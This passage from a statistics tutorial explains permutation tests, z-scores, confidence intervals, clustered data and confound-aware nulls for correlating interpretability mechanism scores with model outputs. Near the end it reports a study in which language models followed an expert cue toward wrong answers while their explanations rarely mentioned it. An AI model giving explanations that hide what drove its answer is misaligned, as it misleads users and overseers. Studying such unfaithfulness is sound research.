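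Ramdas and colleagues prove that any set of reorderings, with any probabilities, gives a valid p-value after one correction. To make the correction, the researcher draws one extra reordering σ₀ from the same distribution and applies its inverse as part of every shuffle. In the four-value example, the corrected p-value is 1/3 with probability 1/6, 2/3 with probability 1/3, and 1 otherwise. The correction fixes a poor choice of shuffles, but the proof still assumes exchangeable data, so it doesn't fix problems caused by dependence between data points.

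The result matters because the ordinary formula can fail under shortcuts that look harmless. One is to pair each random ordering with its reverse, a standard way to reduce noise in simulations. If the test statistic is the sum of the first and last of ten values, using one such pair of shuffles would give p = 1/3 in 49 per cent of tests. Another is to discard shuffles that leave some outputs next to their own scores. The remaining orderings do not in general form a subgroup, so the usual guarantee no longer applies. Drawing uniformly from all orderings avoids these problems for a plain correlation.

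### The shuffle z-score and its variance

The shuffle z-score describes how far the observed value lies from the centre of the null:

z = (observed value − mean of the shuffle null) / standard deviation of the shuffle null.

z is useful partly because the number of shuffles, K, doesn't limit how large or small it can be. With 100 shuffles, p can't go below about 0.01, but z can be 5 or 20. For a single correlation, though, z can be computed without shuffling.

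We can show this by subtracting the mean from each list and then dividing the list by the square root of its sum of squares. This gives rescaled scores u₁ to uₙ and rescaled outputs v₁ to vₙ. Each rescaled list sums to 0 and its squares sum to 1, so r is the sum of the products uᵢvᵢ. A shuffle replaces vᵢ with wᵢ, a randomly chosen member of the v list.

- Every output is equally likely to land in position i, so the average of wᵢ is 0. The mean of r over all shuffles is therefore 0.
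- The average of wᵢ² is 1/n, because the n squares sum to 1.
- For two different positions, the average of wᵢwⱼ is −1/(n(n − 1)). The whole list sums to 0, so the products of different members sum to 0² − 1 = −1, and there are n(n − 1) such products.

The variance of r is the average of (Σuᵢwᵢ)². The squared terms contribute 1/n, since the uᵢ² sum to 1. The cross terms contribute (−1) × (−1/(n(n − 1))), since the products uᵢuⱼ also sum to −1. Adding the two gives

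1/n + 1/(n(n − 1)) = 1/(n − 1).

The standard deviation is 1/√(n − 1), so

z = r√(n − 1).

The derivation works for any two lists that each contain some variation, so it also holds for ranks, with or without ties, and gives z = ρ√(n − 1) for Spearman. In the table for four prompts, the squares of the 24 values average exactly 1/3, which matches 1/(n − 1). Jaffrey and Dushkoff (2020), in *Analytic Formulas for the Sample Moments of the Sample Correlation over Permutations*, checked the variance formula against every permutation of random datasets with three to eight points and found only rounding errors.

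For a single plain correlation, z depends only on the coefficient and the sample size. Ranking mechanisms by z across experiments of different sizes mostly ranks them by sample size. A correlation of 0.05 over 10,000 data points has z = 0.05 × √9,999 = 5.0, while a correlation of 0.6 over 12 data points has z = 0.6 × √11 = 2.0. Yet the mechanism score accounts for only 0.25 per cent of the variance in the output in the large sample, compared with 36 per cent in the small one. Because z cannot exceed √(n − 1), which is 3.3 for 12 data points, even a perfect correlation in the small sample would rank below the correlation of 0.05 in the large one.

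When the null distribution is close to normal, shuffling gives nearly the same p-value as the usual formula. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* reports both p-values for its 21 language models. For one measure of shared representations, with ρ = 0.525, the formula gives p = 0.015 and free shuffling gives p = 0.018. For another, with ρ = 0.136, the values are 0.556 and 0.558.

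### When z is not a normal deviate

Converting z to a p-value with a normal table assumes that the shuffle null is normally distributed, but the variance formula gives only its width. In Example B, where one of eight prompts had the value 30 in both lists, r was 0.945, so z = 0.945 × √7 = 2.5. A normal curve has 0.6 per cent of its area above 2.5.

The exact permutation p-value is 3,541/40,320 = 0.088, about 14 times the figure from the normal distribution. The two 30s land on the same prompt in one shuffle in eight. When they don't, the products of scores and outputs sum to at most 511, so r cannot reach its observed value, for which the extreme prompt alone contributes 30 × 30 = 900. When they do, r reaches its observed value if the correlation across the other seven prompts is at least −0.21, as observed, which happens in 3,541 of their 5,040 orderings.

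The null in this example has a long right tail. Jaffrey and Dushkoff's formula for the average of r³ over all permutations simplifies to the product of the two lists' skewnesses divided by (n − 1)(n − 2). Skewness measures how lopsided a list is and is 0 for a symmetric list. Both lists in Example B have a skewness of about 2.1, which gives the null a skewness of 1.9. When both lists have long tails on the same side, the normal table understates how often shuffling produces high correlations. Untied ranks are symmetric, so Spearman's null has no such skew.

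Rarely firing neurons are an extreme case. Suppose a neuron fires on one input in a sample of 1,000, and its description correctly predicts firing on that input alone. Then r = 1 and z = √999 = 31.6. A normal table would give a p-value below 10⁻²⁰⁰, but a random guess would pick the right input with probability 1/1,000. Samples with a handful of firings would have the same problem in a milder form.

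Ritzwoller and colleagues stress that a shuffle tests whether the two lists are independent, which is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Suppose a mechanism predicts the size of each effect exactly but gets the sign right only by chance. Its scores follow a normal distribution around zero, and each output equals its score or minus its score with equal probability. The true correlation is zero, but the lists are dependent. In large samples, the standard deviation of r is √3 times that of the shuffle null, because the scores largest in magnitude are always paired with the outputs largest in magnitude. A one-sided test at the 5 per cent level would then give a significant positive correlation about 17 per cent of the time.

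Ritzwoller and colleagues describe a remedy by DiCiccio and Romano, which is to divide √n × r by an estimate of its standard deviation, recomputing both r and the estimate in every shuffle. The squared estimate is the average of (xᵢ − x̄)²(yᵢ − ȳ)² divided by the product of the two variances. The test remains exact when the null hypothesis is independence, and in large samples it also has the right error rate when the null hypothesis is zero correlation. *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test* (2020) applies the same approach to ranks.

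### When simulation is worth its cost

Shuffling is most useful for statistics that have no textbook null. In a neuroscience example from *Conditional Modeling and the Jitter Method of Spike Re-sampling*, Amarasingham, Harrison and colleagues (2011) simulated two neurons over 100 trials and found that they fired within a millisecond of each other 575 times. No standard formula gives the expected number of these coincidences, so they shuffled the trial order of one neuron 10,000 times, recounted each time, and used the recounts to get a p-value and a band of values compatible with independence. Statistics that take the maximum over many components also need shuffling, as explained in "Correcting for a search over layers, heads and features". "How averages over datasets hide differences between tasks" discusses z-scores that combine several datasets.

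Simulation also exposes artefacts that the analysis creates, provided the outputs are shuffled before the first step that uses them. Suppose a researcher builds a mechanism score as a weighted sum of 20 activations, choosing the weights that best fit the outputs on 50 prompts. Even if the activations have nothing to do with the outputs, the fit will explain 20/49, or 41 per cent, of the variance on average, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64. Shuffling only the finished scores against the outputs gives a null centred on 0, so this correlation has a z of about 4.5. Shuffling the outputs first and then refitting the weights gives a null centred near 0.64, so the same correlation is no longer unusual.

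*How to predict creativity ratings from written narratives* (2026) applies this rule to a pipeline that predicts human ratings of stories. The researchers permuted the input features, retrained the same regression models and evaluated them with the same four-fold cross-validation. They checked that the Pearson and Spearman correlations between predictions and ratings averaged close to zero. If the averages had been well above zero, the pipeline would have been producing correlation by itself.

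*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses a similar null to test claims about how a language model explains its own answers. The method estimates the effect of each answer option by contrasting an option that a cue points to with an alternative. For the null, the researchers relabelled the options at random in each training item and refitted the effects. A null that fails for lack of usable data would make the real result look better than it is, so they also checked that the shuffled data were usable. The fit can compare two options only if the training items connect them, directly or through other options. In 200 relabellings per fold, the shuffled data always connected the options that the test needed.

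The choice of statistic can also distort the comparison. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) tests features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into simpler parts. Its statistic is the difference between a feature's average activation on two groups of texts. Dividing this difference by the feature's standard deviation, recomputed for each shuffle, made it look larger under random labels than under the real ones, because reconstruction noise dominated the standard deviation under random labels. The paper therefore uses the raw difference. Either statistic can give a valid test if it is calculated the same way for the real and shuffled data.

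### Confidence intervals and what to report

A p-value concerns the hypothesis of no association. A confidence interval gives a range of correlations that are compatible with the data, and so shows whether the association could be strong enough to matter. The classical method for Pearson's r uses Fisher's transform,

f = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) when the pairs follow a bivariate normal distribution. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and transforming the two ends back gives a 95 per cent interval. Many textbooks call f "Fisher's z", but it is unrelated to the shuffle z-score.

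For r = 0.6 over 12 data points, f = 0.693 and the standard error is 1/3, so the interval runs from 0.04 to 0.87. The mechanism could therefore explain almost none of the variance or most of it. For r = 0.05 over 10,000 data points, the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.07, so the linear association is weak, which a reader could not tell from the z of 5 alone.

Fisher's interval can be badly wrong when a few extreme points determine r. In Example B it runs from 0.72 to 0.99, although the correlation depends entirely on one prompt. The bootstrap does not assume normal data. It draws n pairs at random with replacement, keeping each score with its own output, computes r, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of these r values form the interval. In Example B, about 34 per cent of the resamples would leave out prompt 8, since (7/8)⁸ = 0.34, and most of those would have a negative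 correlation, so the lower end of the interval would fall below zero.

A large difference between Fisher's interval and the bootstrap interval is a useful warning. *Better Ways to Improve Standards in Brain-Behavior Correlation Analysis* discusses a dataset of 17 points with outliers and r = 0.49, where Fisher's interval runs from 0.01 to 0.79 and the bootstrap interval runs from −0.19 to 0.87. With very few data points, the bootstrap is unreliable too, because it can only reuse values already in the sample.

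The method for computing confidence intervals for Spearman's ρ is less settled. A common method keeps Fisher's transform but increases the variance to (1 + ρ²/2)/(n − 3). For ρ = 0.6 and n = 12, this gives a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.89. *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* cites simulations in which this method was fairly accurate, but Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025), in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, cite work from 2002 that found such approximations inaccurate. They derive variance estimates that also handle ties, and note that the standard correlation test in R gives an interval only for Pearson.

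A report of a correlation test should therefore give the coefficient, its confidence interval, the number of data points n, the number of shuffles K and the permutation p-value, and state whether the test was one-sided. For the "Mrs Brown" prompts, these would be r = 0.95, a 95 per cent Fisher interval from 0.42 to 0.997, n = 5, all 120 orderings, and a one-sided p of 0.017. The report can also include the z-score of 1.9, but not in place of these numbers, because the same z-score can come from very different correlations. A z of 5, for example, could come from a correlation of 0.05 over 10,000 data points or from one of 0.5 over 101.

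## When data points are not independent

A free shuffle, which can move any output to any data point, assumes that the data points are exchangeable. Tokens from the same prompt usually violate this assumption because they share a topic and much of their context. They tend to have similar mechanism scores and similar outputs. Even if scores and outputs are unrelated, a few prompts that happen to be high on both can produce a sizeable correlation. A free shuffle scatters each prompt's outputs over the whole dataset, so it rarely recreates such coincidences, which makes the null distribution too narrow and the z-score too large.

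Two invented prompts of three tokens each are enough to show the error:

| Prompt | Token | Mechanism score | Model output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| A | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 7 |

Pearson's r is 0.90. Of the 720 orderings of the outputs, 31 give a correlation at least that high, so a free shuffle gives p = 31/720 = 0.043. But the correlation comes entirely from prompt B having higher scores and higher outputs than prompt A. Inside each prompt, the outputs tend to fall as the scores rise (r = −0.5). If the lists were unrelated, the prompt with the higher scores would also have the higher outputs half the time. A block shuffle keeps each prompt's outputs together, so the only other arrangement swaps the two prompts' outputs. That swap gives r = −0.97, so the block p-value is 1/2.

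### How many independent points a dataset is worth

The effective sample size is the number of independent data points that would leave as much room for chance as the real dataset does. For clustered data it depends on the intraclass correlation, here the share of a list's variance that comes from differences between prompts. Suppose N tokens come from prompts of m tokens each, and the intraclass correlations are c₁ for the scores and c₂ for the outputs. If the two lists are unrelated, the variance of r is about

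(1 + (m − 1)c₁c₂) / N,

so the effective sample size is N / (1 + (m − 1)c₁c₂). The extra term arises because each token has m − 1 companions in its prompt, and each companion partly repeats its score and its output.

Take 50 prompts of 200 tokens, which a careless analysis would treat as 10,000 points. A free shuffle gives a standard deviation of 0.010 however similar the tokens are, so a correlation of 0.10 always gets a z-score of 10. The correct figures are very different:

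| Intraclass correlation of both lists | Effective sample size | True standard deviation of r | Correct z for r = 0.10 | False positives at a nominal 5% (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 10 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 3,344 | 0.017 | 5.8 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 197 | 0.071 | 1.4 | 41% |
| 1 | 50 | 0.141 | 0.7 | 45% |

Because c₁ and c₂ are multiplied, clustering in only one list does no harm. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015) confirmed this in *Multi-level block permutation*, using simulated families of twins and siblings. Free shuffling kept the false-positive rate at 5 per cent when at least one variable was independent between relatives, but not when relatives resembled one another on both.

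Language-model activations can be strongly clustered by response. Paul Bogdan, a neuroscientist who works on interpretability, showed this in 2025 with a small reasoning model, R1-Qwen-1.5B, answering 50 multiple-choice questions. He trained a logistic regression on layer 10 activations, drawn from a set of more than 10,000 tokens, to identify which of the 50 responses a token came from. It was right over 90 per cent of the time on held-out tokens, compared with 2 per cent for guessing. The figure was so high that Bogdan suspected an error, but a random forest, a different kind of classifier, still reached 65 per cent.

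The classifier could combine all the activations in the layer, so its accuracy doesn't give the intraclass correlation of any single mechanism score, but it does show how a probe can go wrong. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on single tokens to predict whether the final answer is correct. Every token in a response has the same label, so the probe can memorise each response's label without finding any representation of correctness. Putting all of a response's tokens in either the training data or the test data prevents memorised labels from raising test accuracy. In a correlation test with the same labels, c₂ is 1, so even if c₁ is only 0.5, 10,000 tokens from 50 responses carry about as much information as 100 independent data points.

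Financial data can have the same problem. Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, followed 2,901 US companies over 31 quarters. They estimated that their 89,931 rows were equivalent to between 3,645 and 58,452 independent observations, depending on which financial statement item they analysed.

Data points in a sequence are also dependent when each value tends to be close to the one before it. The variance of r then grows by a factor of about 1 + 2Σaₖbₖ, where aₖ and bₖ are each list's correlation with itself k steps later. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, simulated pairs of unrelated on–off series, 300 steps long, in which each series jumped to a random state with probability 0.1 per step. Here aₖ and bₖ are both 0.9ᵏ, so the factor is 9.5 and the effective sample size is about 31. A standard 5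 per cent test should then wrongly reject independence about half the time, and Harris found that it usually did reject it.

### Shuffles that keep the structure

A restricted shuffle uses only reorderings that leave the dependence in place. The main options preserve and destroy different things:

| Procedure | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle outputs within each prompt | Each prompt's set of outputs, and so its average | The pairing inside prompts, and the order of the outputs |
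| Exchange whole prompts | The order of outputs inside each prompt | The link between a prompt's scores and its own outputs |
| Shift outputs along the sequence, returning the overflow to the start | The order of outputs, except where the end meets the start | The alignment of scores and outputs |
| Keep one data point per prompt, then shuffle freely | Differences between prompts | All information about variation inside prompts |

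Shuffling only within each prompt gives 6 × 6 = 36 possible shuffles in the six-token example. Their mean correlation is 0.93 because they all keep prompt B above prompt A. The observed correlation of 0.90 is below that mean, and p = 31/36 = 0.86. This test only assesses whether the scores track the outputs within a prompt. If either list is constant within each prompt, as the correct-answer labels are, every shuffle gives the same correlation and p is always 1.

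This shuffle still assumes that tokens inside a prompt are exchangeable, which fails if neighbouring tokens resemble one another on both lists. To allow for slow drift in neural recordings, Amarasingham and colleagues divide a recording into 20-millisecond windows and move each firing of a neuron to a random time within its window. For text, one could shuffle outputs within runs of, say, ten tokens. The null would then preserve any trend longer than the window, but not the finer dependence between neighbours.

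Shuffling whole prompts as blocks is valid under any pattern of dependence within a prompt, provided that the prompts are independent of one another. Winkler and colleagues point out that two blocks can be swapped only if they have the same size and internal structure. Prompts of different lengths must therefore be cut to a common length or swapped only with others of equal length. The number of prompts also limits the p-value. Five prompts have 120 orderings, so p cannot fall below 1/120 even if each prompt has a thousand tokens.

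If prompts from the same template resemble one another, the template has to be the block for shuffling. Winkler and colleagues handle such nesting with a tree, in which the researcher marks which branches can be swapped at each level. They applied it to about 500 people in the Human Connectome Project, many of them twins or siblings. With free shuffling, height, weight or body mass index was significantly associated with the thickness or area of the cortex in four small regions. None of the four associations remained significant when the shuffles respected the family structure. In simulations with independent data, the restriction reduced statistical power slightly, with a larger loss in small datasets with complicated trees.

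A circular shift rotates a sequence of L outputs, giving L possible alignments, counting the original. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026) computes all of them at once with a Fourier transform, but the smallest possible p-value is still 1/L, or 0.005 for 200 tokens. The test also assumes that rotation leaves the data's distribution unchanged under the null hypothesis. Outputs that drift upwards through a text violate this assumption, because rotation puts the high values from the end next to the low values from the start.

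The join causes problems even without a drift. *Revisiting the random shift approach for testing in spatial statistics* (2019) examined the same wrap-around on maps and showed that joining distant edges breaks the correlation between neighbours, so the test rejects too often. Statisticians had expected the wrap-around to make spurious findings less likely.

Harris avoids the join by taking a central stretch of one series and sliding the other past it. Only the sliding series has to be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change along the sequence. Sliding it up to 19 steps in each direction gives 39 alignments. Harris could guarantee only that the true alignment would rank first by chance at most 1 time in 20, rather than 1 in 39, because neighbouring alignments give similar results. In the simulations, this version wrongly rejected independence for 10 of 1,000 unrelated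 pairs and detected 869 of 1,000 related ones.

The simplest remedy is to use one data point per prompt. Michaelov and colleagues did a form of this by taking every word from a different sentence. A researcher can pick one token at random from each prompt or average each prompt's scores and outputs. Averaging reduces noise, but it tests whether prompts with higher average scores have higher average outputs, which can be true even when the relationship within prompts is absent or reversed.

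Another option is to compute a correlation within each prompt and treat the 50 correlations as the data, much as Bogdan did when comparing matrices of links between sentences (see "How averages over datasets hide differences between tasks"). Flipping the signs of these correlations at random gives a null distribution for their average. Ritzwoller and colleagues describe this kind of test, which is exact if the correlations are symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis. A trend with token position that both lists share would break this symmetry.

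### What changes with the choice of null

*Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of building a null on recordings of brain activity. The recordings came from scalp electrodes on 121 people as they listened to a story of about 15 minutes. A linear model used the recordings to reconstruct features of the speech, such as its changing loudness. The statistic was the correlation between the reconstructed and the actual feature.

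For loudness in five-second windows, random shuffling gave by far the narrowest null distribution. Real loudness and the reconstruction both change slowly, but shuffled loudness jumps from sample to sample, so it hardly correlates with any slow signal. Geirnaert and colleagues judged random shuffling inappropriate because it makes chance correlations between two slow signals look significant.

Circular shifting gave a broad null with a mean above zero and a second bump at high correlations, because a small shift leaves slow signals almost aligned. Loudness correlates with itself over about 2.5 seconds in each direction, so 100 sufficiently separated shifts would need a recording of at least 4.25 minutes. A third method, phase scrambling, also gave a broad null. It splits the signal into frequencies and shifts each one by a random amount, which preserves how much of each frequency the signal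 contains but destroys sharp events such as sound onsets.

They adopted misalignment, which pairs each reconstruction with real speech from another part of the recording. The closest equivalent for a language model is swapping whole prompts. They had no correct null to check the four methods against, so the case for misalignment rests on reasoning about what each method preserves. The case against random shuffling is stronger, because shuffling visibly destroys a property that affects the size of chance correlations.

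Misalignment can yield too few shuffles, and Geirnaert and colleagues offer a method that needs fewer. They apply Fisher's transform to the null correlations, estimate the standard deviation of the transformed values, and assume a normal distribution. Thresholds set this way for a 5 per cent false-positive rate typically had a true rate between 4.5 and 5.5 per cent. The textbook variance of 1/(N − 3) would have been too small, because it assumes independent samples.

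In the study of US companies, by contrast, the choice of null changed the size of the finding but not the p-value. Experts had labelled which of 71 types of corporate action, such as taking on new debt, directly affect which of 11 financial items. Jonnalagedda and colleagues tested each action-item pair statistically and measured how well the results separated direct from not-direct effects of the same action. The AUROC, which is the probability that a direct pair scores higher than a not-direct one, was 0.658, compared with 0.5 for random scores.

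They compared the observed value of 0.658 with eight nulls of 400 shuffles each. Shuffling the labels, or reassigning whole histories of actions between companies, gave nulls centred on 0.501. Circular shifts within each company gave means of up to 0.556. These shifts change when companies take an action but not which companies take it, and companies that take an action differ from the others in ways that favour the direct pairs. No shuffle under any null reached the observed value, so p was at its minimum of 0.0025. But the gap between the observed value and the null's mean fell from 0.157 to as little as 0.102 with circular shifts, and the z-score fell from about 5 to 3.6.

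The null with the highest mean was not the best one, because it preserved much of the real effect. The test looked at the four quarters after each action, so with a shift of only one quarter the AUROC stayed between 0.627 and 0.675. With shifts of five to eight quarters, it fell to about 0.5. Jonnalagedda and colleagues therefore used only shifts of at least five quarters for their main comparison, which gave an excess over the null of 0.120. On the same kind of comparison, longitudinal LiNGAM, a more elaborate method, had a higher AUROC of 0.700, but its null averaged 0.643, so its excess was only 0.057. For token sequences, the equivalent precaution is to exclude shifts shorter than the distance over which the scores or outputs are autocorrelated.

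### Uncorrelated but not independent

A plain permutation test can also fail when every data point comes from a different prompt, because it tests for independence and not just for zero correlation. If the spread of the outputs depends on the score, the test can reject too often or too rarely.

Suppose the score is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the average output is zero at every score, so the true correlation is zero. Suppose also that the outputs have a standard deviation of 3 at scores of −1 and 1 but only 1 at a score of 0. In large samples, a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level then finds a positive correlation about 8 per cent of the time, because the most variable outputs occur at the extreme scores, where they affect r most. If the two standard deviations are swapped, the rate drops below 0.1 per cent and the test misses real but weak correlations.

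DiCiccio and Romano (2017), in *Robust Permutation Tests For Correlation And Regression Coefficients*, prove that this error can be arbitrarily large in either direction. Their remedy, the studentised test, divides r by an estimated standard error in every shuffle. For simulations in the 2015 technical report behind the paper, they built two uncorrelated lists that tended to be extreme on the same data points. At a nominal level of 5 per cent, the plain test's rejection rate rose from 10 per cent with 10 points to 29 per cent with 200. The studentised test rejected 7 per cent of the time with 200 points, but it was less accurate at intermediate sizes, rejecting 11 per cent of the time with 50 points.

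Studentising the test can change the conclusion in either direction. For the numbers of sheep and cattle on 19 Australian farms, the plain test gave p = 0.039 and the studentised test gave p = 0.167. For blood pressure and obesity in 30 people, the plain test gave p = 0.091 and the studentised test gave p = 0.009. Those 30 people were a random subset of 462, and the correlation across all 462 was 0.23, so the studentised result was probably right.

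Using ranks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test* simulates data in which half the points have a correlation of 0.9 and the other half −0.9, so the overall correlation is zero. Such data could come from a mechanism with opposite effects on two kinds of task. With 200 points and a nominal level of 5 per cent, the plain Spearman test found a positive correlation 9.5 per cent of the time, while the studentised version found one 4.9 per cent of the time. A plain Pearson test would find one about 15 per cent of the time in large samples.

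Studentising does not correct for clustered tokens, because the proof assumes that the pairs are independent of one another. A researcher with 10,000 tokens from 50 prompts would have to reduce them to 50 pairs, one per prompt, before running the studentised test.

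## Choosing a null that tests the rival explanation

A free shuffle breaks every link between mechanism scores and model outputs, so finding a stronger correlation in the real data than in the shuffled data rules out only the claim that the scores and outputs are unrelated. That claim is rarely plausible in a neural network, because most activations and outputs depend on the input text, and many properties of the text can link them even if the proposed mechanism plays no role.

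Suppose a researcher proposes that a certain neuron raises the logit of the next word. The mechanism score is the neuron's activation and the model output is the word's logit. In fact nothing later in the network reads this neuron, so switching it off would leave every logit unchanged. But the neuron tends to be more active before common words, and common words tend to get higher logits. Here are eight invented words:

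| Word | Frequency | Mechanism score | Model output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rare | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | rare | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | rare | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | rare | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | common | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | common | 5 | 7 |
| 7 | common | 7 | 5 |
| 8 | common | 7 | 7 |

Pearson's r is 32/40 = 0.80. Of the 2,520 distinguishable orderings of the outputs, 48 give a correlation at least that high, so p = 0.019. More data would make the wrong conclusion look more certain. With 800 words in the same pattern, r would still be 0.80, but the shuffle z-score would be 0.80 × √799 = 22.6, and the observed correlation would exceed every shuffled one in any run of practical length.

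Word frequency is a confound here because it affects both lists. It also inflated the correlations of the Common Crawl similarity scores in the checkpoint study by Michaelov and colleagues. A useful null has to keep the confound's effect and remove only what the mechanism is supposed to add.

### Holding the confound fixed

One option is a restricted shuffle, which moves outputs only among words of similar frequency. The table allows 36 such orderings, with a mean correlation of 0.80. Of these, 27 match or exceed the observed value, so p = 0.75 and the observed correlation is no longer evidence for the neuron. If the confound is continuous, the researcher has to divide it into bins, and wide bins don't fully remove its influence.

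Partial correlation uses regression instead of bins. The researcher predicts the mechanism scores from the confound, predicts the outputs from the confound, and correlates the two sets of prediction errors (the residuals). With a single confound f, this comes to

r(x,y given f) = (r(x,y) − r(x,f) × r(y,f)) / √( (1 − r(x,f)²)(1 − r(y,f)²) ).

If the confound f were the only link between x and y, and all relationships were linear, we would expect x and y to correlate at r(x,f) × r(y,f). In the example, scores and outputs each correlate at 0.894 with frequency (coded 0 for rare and 1 for common). The product is 0.80, which matches the correlation between scores and outputs, so the partial correlation is zero.

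Assuming a straight line when controlling for log frequency can leave a strong correlation between two quantities that depend only on frequency. Suppose five words have log frequencies of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the mechanism score is the square of the log frequency (1, 4, 9, 16, 25), and the output doubles at each step (2, 4, 8, 16, 32). After a linear control for log frequency, the partial correlation is 0.98, because both curves lie above their fitted lines at the ends and below them in the middle. If the researcher converts all three lists to ranks first, the residuals are all zero, which leaves nothing to correlate.

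A study of 38 language models shows how much this choice can matter with real data. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) asked whether models that write differently also make different mistakes. For each pair of models, the score measured how little one model's answers to open-ended prompts help a compression program shorten the other's, after subtracting what the same answers predict with their bytes shuffled. The output was how often the pair gave the same wrong answer to benchmark questions, corrected for chance. The score is a statistical predictor, not a mechanism inside a network, but it faces the same kind of confound, since a pair's capability is related to both the score and the output. Tieman and Markou controlled for the pair's average accuracy and the accuracy gap between its two models.

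| Control for capability | Mean rank correlation over ten benchmarks | 95% interval | Benchmarks with a negative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.269 | −0.318 to −0.220 | 10 |
| Linear | −0.077 | −0.188 to +0.034 | 8 |
| Quadratic (adds squares and a product term) | −0.140 | −0.246 to −0.035 | 9 |
| Ranks | −0.148 | −0.245 to −0.050 | 9 |

An inadequate control can hide an association as well as create one. A reader who saw only the linear version would conclude that the association might be zero. Tieman and Markou traced the difference to curvature. After the linear adjustment, the squared and product terms still explained about 30 per cent of the remaining variation in the ranked outputs and some of the variation in the ranked scores. On seven of the ten benchmarks, the parts they explained were positively correlated with each other, which pulled a negative estimate towards zero.

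Ranks handle any relationship that consistently rises or falls, but they can leave some confounding behind when the confound's effects add up on the original scale. The better reason to believe the figure of about −0.15 is that two quite different controls both produce it. Either way, capability accounts for nearly half of the raw correlation.

How well the researcher measures a confound can matter as much as how they control for it. The main analysis also controlled for how much a pair's answers differ in meaning, as measured by an embedding model. The partial correlation was −0.216 with a small embedding model, but −0.128 and −0.106 with two stronger ones.

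### Comparing with untrained networks

Partial correlation removes only the confounds that someone has measured. Another approach is to rerun the whole analysis on an untrained network, which cannot contain the mechanism.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. For a neural network version, Méloux and colleagues set the parameters of BERT, an early transformer language model, to random numbers. They ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and extracted principal components, the directions along which the activations vary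 most. Several components correlated at p < 0.05 with whether the review was positive or negative. A simple probe on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it was not trained on.

The probe probably works on new sentences because a random network's activations still carry information about its input. A review containing "awful" produces different activations from one containing "superb". Testing many components will always produce some small p-values (see "Correcting for a search over layers, heads and features"), but that does not explain the probe's success on new sentences. A test that shuffles the sentiment labels would correctly reject the hypothesis of no relation, but it would not rule out that any network with this architecture, trained or not, would give the same result.

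The formal test by Méloux and colleagues addresses that possibility:

1. Choose a statistic, such as a probe's accuracy or the correlation between importance scores and the effects of interventions.
2. Compute it on the trained network.
3. Draw new random parameters B times and repeat the entire analysis on each random network, including any fitting.
4. Compute the permutation p-value, with the random networks in place of shuffles.

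The team applied this test to every layer of BERT with B = 20. For sentiment, they trained and tested probes on 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained model easily beat random guessing, but none was significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, they used 500 sentences, and only the middle layers stayed significant. The effect sizes also shrank substantially.

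With only twenty random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 = 0.048. A layer is therefore significant at the 5 per cent level only if it beats all twenty, and if even one random network does as well, p rises to 0.095. No layer could pass a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of layers tested. BERT's advantage over the random networks also grew in its later layers, so the sentiment result is weak evidence that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, but much better evidence that comparing a probe with random guessing exaggerates what training contributed.

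Researchers can also choose which parameters to randomise. In a third experiment, on the geographic locations of named places, the team kept the trained word embeddings of a small Pythia model and randomised only the transformer layers above them. The embeddings may already contain some geography, so this null tests what the later layers add. The trained model's final layers outperformed this null.

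Méloux and colleagues describe beating random networks as a very low bar. Several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour can clear it, because the comparison tests only whether training matters.

### Random directions and scrambled labels

Many mechanism scores are weighted sums of activations, and the weights define a direction in activation space. When such a score correlates with the output, two rival explanations need testing. Almost any direction might have correlated with the output, or the fitting procedure might have found a good direction whatever labels it received.

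For the first, the researcher draws random directions and computes the same statistic for each. The directions should reflect how the activations vary, which is typically far more along some directions than others. If the activations have a variance of 9 along one axis and 1 along another, a direction drawn uniformly still puts equal weight on both axes on average. Drawing directions from a normal distribution with the activations' covariance, then scaling them to the same length, favours the first axis and gives a tougher comparison.

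For the second, the researcher shuffles the labels and refits the direction, as in the earlier example of fitting 20 unrelated activations to 50 prompts.

*What Would Falsify It?* applied both nulls to the same direction and got opposite results. Language models answered multiple-choice questions that began with a sentence saying an expert favoured a particular wrong option. This cue made the three main models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, yet their explanations rarely mentioned it. The study tested whether the computation behind the explanation still used the cue. For each pair of options, it fitted a direction that separates the activations under one cue from those under the other. It then erased that direction and measured how far the model's next-token prediction at the start of its explanation moved towards the prediction under the other cue.

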